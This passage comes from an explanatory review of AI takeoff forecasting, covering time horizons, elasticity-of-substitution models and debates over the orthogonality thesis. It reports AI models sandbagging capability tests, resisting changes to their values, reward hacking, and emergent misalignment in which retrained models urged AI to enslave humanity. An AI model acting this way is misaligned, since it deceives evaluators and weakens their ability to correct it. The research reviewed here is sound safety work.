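Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the measure. If A grows as e^(t²), its percentage growth rate rises every year, but log A grows as t², which is slower than any exponential. A forecaster who reports that AI progress has become super-exponential therefore has to name the measure, since a critic using log A could describe the same history as a slowdown in percentage terms.

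A vertical asymptote does remain when A is replaced by log A. If A goes to infinity on a certain date, so does log A, because the logarithm of an unbounded quantity is also unbounded. Ord calls two measures similar when neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, and shows that if growth diverges on one of them, it also diverges on the other. A theorist can therefore ask whether an intelligence explosion would have an asymptote without first choosing between A and log A.

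This is less useful than it sounds, because Ord thinks a minimum length for the feedback loop would very likely prevent an asymptote. That leaves how fast AI would improve and for how long, and the speed depends on the units.

Even an asymptote can come from the choice of measure when two measures are not similar. Suppose a system fails at 4% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year:

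| Year | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

If a system's reliability rises by one percentage point a year from 96% to 100%, the number of tasks per failure rises by a third, then by half, then doubles, and then becomes infinite. A chart of tasks per failure looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, but the steady gain in reliability behind it is impressive, not mysterious. Ord, who uses time between failures as the example, compares such cases to a singularity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity at the black hole's edge came from the coordinates and not from anything physical there.

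Ord observes that a time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could complete every task of the kind in the test, however long. It might still be bad at learning from experience or at creative work, and it might need far more computation than another system to do the same tasks. Similarly, unlimited computing efficiency would not guarantee good results in fields where there is no clear way to judge the output.

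The issue affects forecasts in which time horizons grow ever faster, on the reasoning that a fully general AI would have an infinite one. In the AI Futures Model, one setting controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

### The case for measuring in hours

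A time horizon can be useful without being a scale of intelligence. Hours have a true zero, so "the horizon has doubled" is a meaningful statement about task length, whatever it implies about capability. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, which links the measure to economic value.

Lewis thinks the link between time horizons and economic effects is weak, because a system that can complete eight-hour tasks cannot necessarily do a day's work. In 2025 and early 2026, horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats about the speed-up. Coding agents later changed how many programmers work, but there is no corresponding change in the horizon trend. Lewis still regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress, since money is at least the right unit for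 economic effects.

The stronger defence of time horizons is that they are useful for forecasting. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast scores on future benchmarks, because tests hard enough for future models do not exist yet. Time horizons put GPT-2 on the same graph as models that write complex programs, and forecasters can extend the line. Their forecasts hold if the trend continues, even if the steps on the scale are not equal amounts of capability.

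Forecasting time horizons has worked fairly well so far. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. In November METR's longest estimate for a public model was 27 hours, though METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison with the forecast is loose.

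The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about four months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

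METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, when it revised its tasks in January 2026. That rate multiplies horizons by about 3.6 each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports a much faster recent rate, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

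METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is for people, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours. The human times are also probably too long, since METR's testers knew less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if human time hardly predicts whether AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding as a field where human time and AI success were only weakly related.

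The largest gap is in tasks that call for judgement, which research taste also depends on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how, in the November study, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score work as well, but a trend in checkable tasks cannot show when they will be good at it.

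## Takeoff models with several variables

Much of the work in AI research has a result that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, but some of the work calls for judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. An AI system that does the checkable part of a project in minutes still has to wait for people to do the rest. A single capability variable cannot represent such a system. To predict how much the system speeds up research, a model must also include how far extra output on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others.

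### Complements and substitutes

Economists call this quantity the elasticity of substitution. It is high when a team can get the same result by doing more of one kind of work and less of another. It is zero when the kinds of work must be done in fixed proportions, just as each bicycle frame needs two wheels and extra wheels add nothing. Tasks are called complements when the elasticity between them is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

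Most models put the elasticity, σ (sigma), into a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (w₁x₁^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, each x is the output on one task, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, this is Fourati's formula for combining ability scores, with ρ in place of p. AI research is a particular use, unlike a general score, so someone could in principle measure its elasticity.

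Suppose that all tasks have equal weight, every x starts at 1, and AI speeds up half of the tasks a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98. The arithmetic is the same as for a project with sequential steps, where half of the time almost disappears and the other half remains. Even infinitely fast AI could only double output. If σ is 2, output is (0.5 × √100 + 0.5)² = 30.25, and it can keep growing without limit as AI gets faster.

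| Tasks that AI speeds up a hundredfold | Elasticity | Output, compared with before | Ceiling if AI were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Half | 1 | 10 times | None |
| Half | 2 | 30 times | None |
| 90% | 0.5 | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 0.5 | 50 times | 100 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, the slowest abilities matter more than the average. In the first row, doubling AI's speed on the half of tasks it already does well would raise output by only 0.5%, while doubling its speed on the slow half would raise output by 98%. A capability index that averaged the two speeds would instead almost double in the first case and rise by 1% in the second.

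The table assumes that people stay at their old tasks. If AI takes over half of the tasks completely and everyone moves to the other half, effort there doubles. Output then rises by a factor of 3.9, and the ceiling is 4 instead of 2. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, moving everyone to the remaining 10% raises output by a factor of 53 instead of 9.2, with a ceiling of 100. A bottleneck is therefore much less severe if many researchers can switch to the remaining tasks and do useful work there.

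According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited speed on that 26% would raise research output by 35% if people kept their current tasks, or by 83% if they all moved to the remaining 74%. AI also helps people with that remaining work, so its total effect could be larger.

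### Weak links

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to economic growth in 2017. In their model, AI can automate tasks in both production and research. As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) recount in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI could in principle take over generating ideas and cause a growth singularity, but activities that are hard to improve hold growth back.

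Economists call this the Baumol effect. As automated tasks become cheap, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the total cost and set the overall pace. In the project with sequential steps, the slow half takes 50% of the time before AI and 99% afterwards.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most of the one-variable models, developed a 2026 model with Christopher Tonetti that again lets AI automate the production of both goods and ideas. Because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, slowly improving human labour holds growth down. In another paper that year, Jones argues that such "weak links" can prevent the acceleration one might expect from automation. In these models, the result depends mainly on the elasticity and on how long people continue to do essential tasks.

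Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the idea to separate research fields, from cancer treatment to software design. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The same AI system could therefore transform software research but have little effect on a field that relies on slow clinical trials.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

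Extra variables can also strengthen a takeoff. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors with two kinds of feedback. Technology from one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

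Two sectors can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software speeds up further software progress by 0.6% and progress in computer chips by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up further chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because a 1% improvement would have to speed up its own progress by more than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough. A larger network accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, exceeds 1.

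In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. This finding is the main difference between their model and the weak-link models. Slow tasks still hold back fast ones in their model, but the human share of the work can shrink quickly enough to keep relaxing that limit.

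The speed of automation therefore determines the result, but there is little evidence about what that speed will be. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would constrain progress. The six-year figure also assumes that software research becomes fully automated, which is the hardest step in the weak-link models.

### Separating efficiency from capability

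In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) derives how fast automation has to be. The model splits the single variable of earlier work into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks that AI can do. Capability, in a narrower sense than elsewhere, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed.

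Both parts depend on the level of technology, A. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). Progress follows the same equation as in the one-variable models, with total research output in place of the number of researchers. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. An intelligence explosion then requires two conditions:

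λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If η is 1, the condition on efficiency is the one-variable condition that λ exceeds β. The condition on capability is new and comes from the ceiling on research. With unlimited AI labour and everyone working on the tasks left to people, research output equals the human workforce multiplied by

(human-only share)^(−1/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this ceiling quadruples each time the human-only share halves. It can rise without limit even though AI never takes over the last task. The capability condition sets how fast the share has to shrink.

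Rapid progress in efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, or the reverse. If only efficiency improves fast enough, people become the bottleneck because they still have to do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves fast enough, the same compute has to cover more tasks. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 1,000 never has the equivalent of more than 2,000 researchers, however many tasks its AI learns to do.

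Tadepalli estimates a return for each part, which has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, and the capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges in the published evidence.

| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
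|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, fewer than meet either condition alone. Tadepalli does not treat this figure as a probability, because the data are weak and come from the past. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is firmer, since efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. At the central estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

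The speed of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from 9% a year to a more than threefold improvement each year. The lowest counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training. The highest is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. This measure is closer to the quantity used in the takeoff model, but the data cover only a few AI models over a short period.

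### How the capability estimate is made

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that is automated from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli then calculates the capability return from the growth of time horizons, the share of that growth due to software, and the growth of research staff.

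The capability return is high partly because of the inputs chosen. It falls from 3.45 to about 1.4 if each doubling automates the smallest plausible amount of work, and to about the same level if the elasticity is zero instead. If both are true, it falls to about 0.5 and the capability condition fails. Faster growth in time horizons, such as METR reported in November, would raise the capability return but could not ease the limit on efficiency.

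The more basic problem is that the calculation again ranks all research tasks on a single scale, this time by length. It counts a short task that needs good judgement as automated before a long but routine one. METR's own results show that AI lags on work that is hard to check, so there might be some research that AI still couldn't do even with longer time horizons. If that part never shrank, the capability condition would eventually fail, whatever the trend in time horizons.

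Even a permanent bottleneck could allow a very large increase in research effort before it took effect. If 5% of research always required people, the ceiling would be 20 times today's human research effort at an elasticity of zero and about 2,200 times at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. Approaching the higher figure would require all researchers to work productively on that 5%. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions such assumptions because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI finds this implausible, though it still expects that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion.

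Tadepalli's model also treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work on it, as the one-variable models do for research as a whole. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is part of the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### Labour, compute and data as separate limits

The compute in Tadepalli's model only runs AI researchers. Companies also need compute for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues treat the two uses as separate inputs, alongside human labour, training compute and data. In their model, the strength of the feedback loop is the product of the effects at each step, so a shortage of any important input can weaken the whole loop.

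The least certain step is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this, and the size of the increase depends on which inputs are scarce. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments are the scarce input, millions of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

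Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their estimates range from perfect complements to substitutes, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The estimates differ largely because compute can be counted in calculations or in full-size experiments. A single calculation has become much cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, but a full-size experiment has become more expensive as models have grown. Heavy spending on compute therefore suggests that compute is replacing labour if research depends on the number of calculations, but that the two are complements if it depends on full-size experiments.

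Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone would not be possible if the second reading is right, because experiments would have to keep growing as algorithms improve. Suppose a company can run ten full-size experiments a year. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it could run twenty experiments of the old size. But the next model also uses the better algorithms, so a full-size experiment is now twice as large, and the company can still run only ten.

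Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already predict some results from very small runs and might learn to predict more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies fixed compute and the months it could take to train each new system as major obstacles. It still finds that AI software is probably improving fast enough to overcome diminishing returns.

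The published growth models do not settle the matter either. Those that Tadepalli cites set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, but those values are based on how capital and labour replace each other in the whole economy, and AI research could be quite different.

A shortage of training compute might also slow the search for better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Past progress in software might therefore be a poor guide to progress with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation: researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. With fixed compute, they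 might have found different ones.

Data limits some kinds of work more than others. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Data is less of a limit in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's own attempts. AI research partly shares this advantage, since an AI agent can change a program and measure the result.

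Human labour remains a limit wherever AI cannot do an essential step. Chan and colleagues give debugging as an example, since GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier models usually beat people at optimisation problems but rarely solved complex debugging problems.

### Slower takeoff, delayed takeoff or no change

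Uneven abilities can turn a lasting acceleration into a temporary one, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training an AI system has two equally expensive parts and AI halves the cost of one every year. Total cost falls by 25% in the first year, 17% in the second and 10% in the third, and can never fall below half the original. Progress also stalls when an algorithm gets close to its natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

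Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, because the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, though the acceleration might spread to broad ones, for example if AI discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

A bottleneck can also delay a takeoff and make it more abrupt. Suppose AI is a million times as fast as people at every task it can do, and the elasticity is 0.5. If 99% of tasks are automated and people haven't changed jobs, research is about 100 times as fast as before. Automating the last 1% raises that to a million times, a 10,000-fold jump. If everyone had already moved to the last 1% of tasks, the jump would be about 100-fold. Before the jump, the overall speed of research would give little indication of how much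 unused AI ability had built up.

A jump of this size requires the last tasks to be automated at about the same time. That could happen if they all depend on one missing ability, such as learning from months of experience, because a single advance could then automate them all. If they depend on unrelated abilities, AI will probably take them over one at a time and the acceleration will be more gradual. Developers also have good reason to work on the bottleneck instead of speeding up tasks that are already fast, and this would leave less unused ability to take effect once the bottleneck is removed. The bottleneck would also have to be a missing AI ability, since automating the last task would not provide more chips or shorten an experiment.

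In other cases, the extra variables hardly change the forecast. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1, AI's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. If all the relevant abilities rise together, one number can represent them. Even when abilities are uneven and tasks are complementary, the human-only share shrinks so fast in Tadepalli's central estimate that long-run acceleration depends on efficiency alone, as it would in a one-variable model.

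AI companies could narrow down these possibilities without publishing their research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the two are complements, and a sudden supply of AI researchers would speed up progress by much less than it increased the number of researchers.

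## Whether capability can be separated from values

Takeoff models describe what AI can do, but not what it tends to do. Even those with several variables assume that a system able to do research will do it when asked. Arguments about catastrophe then add the system's aims as a separate matter. The usual justification for this separation is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom published in 2012. It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Bostrom's description of intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

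### Three readings of the thesis

People use the thesis to support three different claims:

- The possibility reading: for almost any level of intelligence and almost any goal, there could be an agent that has both.
- The independence reading: among the systems that developers actually build, capability gives no information about values.
- The measurement reading: a tester can find out what a system is able to do without knowing its goals.

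As Bostrom words it, the orthogonality thesis claims only that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Chess engines make this plausible, since a programmer can set an engine to win or to lose. Intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though almost any height can go with almost any weight.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) explains where the thesis enters the argument for catastrophic risk. Power is useful for many goals, so capable agents may tend to seek it. On the possibility reading, a sufficiently intelligent system need not have good aims. This does not make bad aims likely, so Tarsney lists the difficulty of alignment as a further premise. Anyone who assumes that each rise on a capability index increases danger, with values held fixed, relies on the independence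 reading. A company that ties its precautions to capability thresholds relies on the measurement reading, because a dangerous system that deliberately underperformed on a test could score below the threshold.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis in one sense but deny that it can do its job in the argument for existential risk. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

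1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people could not control it if it did.
2. Any level of intelligence can accompany any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk for humanity.

In their view, both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every domain of interest. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

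Müller and Cannon then use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises, which makes the thesis doubtful. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and they sometimes adopt new ones and act on them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. An intellect far beyond a human's should be able to do the same.

If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody because they consider only what happens on the board. A Go program would become dangerous only if it worked out that it cannot win while switched off, or that it could bribe its opponent. To do that, it would have to look beyond the game and reconsider what is relevant. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order,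 with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no principled reason why a system that can widen its view that far would not also ask whether some things matter more than Go.

They consider two assumptions that could rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, which would leave nothing to reflect on. The other is that an AI could recognise its goal as wrong and still lack the motivation to change it. They think nobody has given either assumption the defence it needs. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly.

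### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But until it changed its goal, it would judge the alternatives by how many paperclips they would produce, and keeping its goal would nearly always produce more. The exceptions come from bargaining, as when a more powerful AI promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching goals and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses.

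Häggström also distinguishes an AI's ability to consider a thought from its acceptance of that thought. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, since people can, but it need not conclude that it would be. The claim may be false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and if "bad" means "causes suffering", the player can agree without changing its plans, because suffering has no bearing on its goal.

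The reply would fail if three contested positions in moral philosophy were all correct: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are correct but does not rule it out. He also concedes that it is somewhat circular to defend stable goals by imagining an agent that already has one. People might not be safe even if a superintelligence followed an objective morality. If that morality required maximizing pleasure, the superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

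If the claim is only that capability and values can be separated, Häggström has the stronger argument. People revise their goals, which shows that general intelligence allows revision, but not that every intelligent agent will revise its goals or that the revisions will lead towards kindness. The risk argument also requires only that some dangerous goals can survive reflection, not that all goals can. Häggström's reply does not depend on a single scale either, because he treats intelligence as multidimensional and counts a change as an increase only if some abilities rise and none fall.

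The reply is much less informative about the systems that companies train. Unlike a paperclip maker, a system with many conflicting preferences has no single standard by which to judge changes to itself, and reflection could move it far from its original preferences. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, in which reflection leads to one of several stable goals depending on the starting point. Developers would then have to learn which starting points lead to acceptable goals, which they can't do through philosophy alone.

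### Values as part of intelligence

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence could not work without values built into it. In organisms, the two evolved together. A foul taste is unpleasant and also predicts illness, and animals notice dangers and opportunities while largely ignoring the background. Values direct an organism to what deserves attention. Without them, it would face the frame problem, which is that no agent can check every consequence that might matter. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, allows around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. The real world has no such limit, so an agent that tried to judge every possible step by its effect on paperclip production would never start acting.

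Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values, and so they absorb both. In Heylighen's view, there is zero probability that a language model asked to plan a paperclip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen also argues that language models, unlike organisms, do not have to keep themselves alive, and that natural selection has not given them a drive to survive or dominate.

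The frame problem shows that a capable agent needs a learned sense of what is relevant, but relevance to a goal is different from human decency. A chess program concentrates on promising moves instead of examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, and "promising" means only "likely to win". Evolution shaped an animal's knowledge and values for the same end, whereas a developer can give a model most of its knowledge first and change its conduct afterwards. A model trained on human writing also learns to continue frauds, threats and the speeches of villains.

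A system trained on human writing probably starts out much closer to human values than a system with a goal chosen at random from all possible goals. This counts against the independence reading but not against the possibility reading. It also doesn't show how well those values would hold up under further training.

### What abler models prefer

In early 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a relationship between capability and values in 23 language models. They made each model choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They put the same choice in both orders, and then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would explain a model's answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model prefers outcome x to outcome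 y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If x is one point higher on average and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. When the numbers predict a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were random. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

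The content of the models' preferences also changed. More capable models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. They were more opposed to gaining coercive power, but also to having their own values changed in future. Their preference for non-coercive power showed no trend. Preferences could be coherent without being decent. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

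The study is evidence against the independence reading, since none of these trends should exist if capability gave no information about values. It does not support the claim that more capable models simply have better values, because some trends are toward better values and others toward worse ones. The study measures what models say in forced choices, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the results do not show models actively resisting changes to their values. Some of the added coherence may reflect competence, since a weak model that misreads questions will contradict itself whatever it prefers. Larger models may also have had different safety training.

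### When training a skill changes values

Changing one model is a more direct test than comparing many. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour that had nothing to do with code. They call this emergent misalignment. It occurred in several leading models, according to Nature Asia, a website of the journal's publisher. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the retrained version did so more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, Nature Asia reports, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

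The same effect appears in other models and with other kinds of training data. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the openly available Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%.

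In *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier account of the experiment by Betley and colleagues, giving an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security, prevented the broader misalignment. The code alone therefore does not explain the change. The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would write such code for an unsuspecting user. Work on the models' internal activity fits this explanation. The survey describes a single pattern of activity that made up to half of a normal model's answers misaligned when researchers added it. Removing the pattern from a misaligned model reversed the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument that models learn the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one.

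These experiments support the possibility reading, since a single model's dispositions can change greatly without the model first becoming more or less intelligent. They also undermine the common inference from the thesis that developers can train a new skill without changing a model's values. *Knowingly Wrong* lists cases in which emergent misalignment came from reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring of its work, and even from training rewards with no harmful content. A company that trains its models hard to be better AI researchers could change their values by accident and not notice, because some retrained models behave well on general tests and badly only when a prompt resembles their training data.

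The results also count against Heylighen's confidence. GPT-4o had learned values that looked acceptable from human writing, but training it on one narrow task displaced them in a fifth of its answers to those questions.

### Wrong goals and scattered errors

The orthogonality thesis takes for granted that an intelligent system has a final goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated how far the failures of AI models look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30. A model that makes the same mistake every time has a bias, and one whose mistakes differ from one attempt to the next has a high variance. The two add up to the total error:

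error = bias² + variance

This measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a better model has 0.05 of each. The better model's total error is a quarter of the first model's, but its incoherence is 50% instead of 25%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their "incoherence"). Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical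 surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This bears on the independence reading because it suggests that greater capability does not reliably bring a more consistent aim. But all their main tasks had a clear right answer, and they believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. If training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that systematic error would dominate, because a better model would learn the wrong objective more exactly. The models they tested date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's.

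The findings of Hägele and colleagues conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two outcomes, which is a short task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more coherent on easy questions. A system could have stable preferences and still act on them erratically over a long project. Better error correction would then make its conduct more consistent without improving its aims. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and the bias did not change.

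### Measuring tendencies alongside abilities

Capability tests usually assume that more of the measured quantity is better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that this is wrong for propensities, since a system can be too cautious as well as too reckless. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10, a reckless one tries for the $500, and only a system between the two extremes picks the second option.

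They therefore give each task an "ideal band" from b₁ to b₂. The chance of success is high when the system's propensity, θ, falls inside it:

P(success) = A σ(a(θ − b₁)) σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and A scales the peak to 1. If b₂ rises without limit, too much of the propensity never reduces success, and the formula becomes a standard one for capability, so a single framework can measure both propensities and capabilities.

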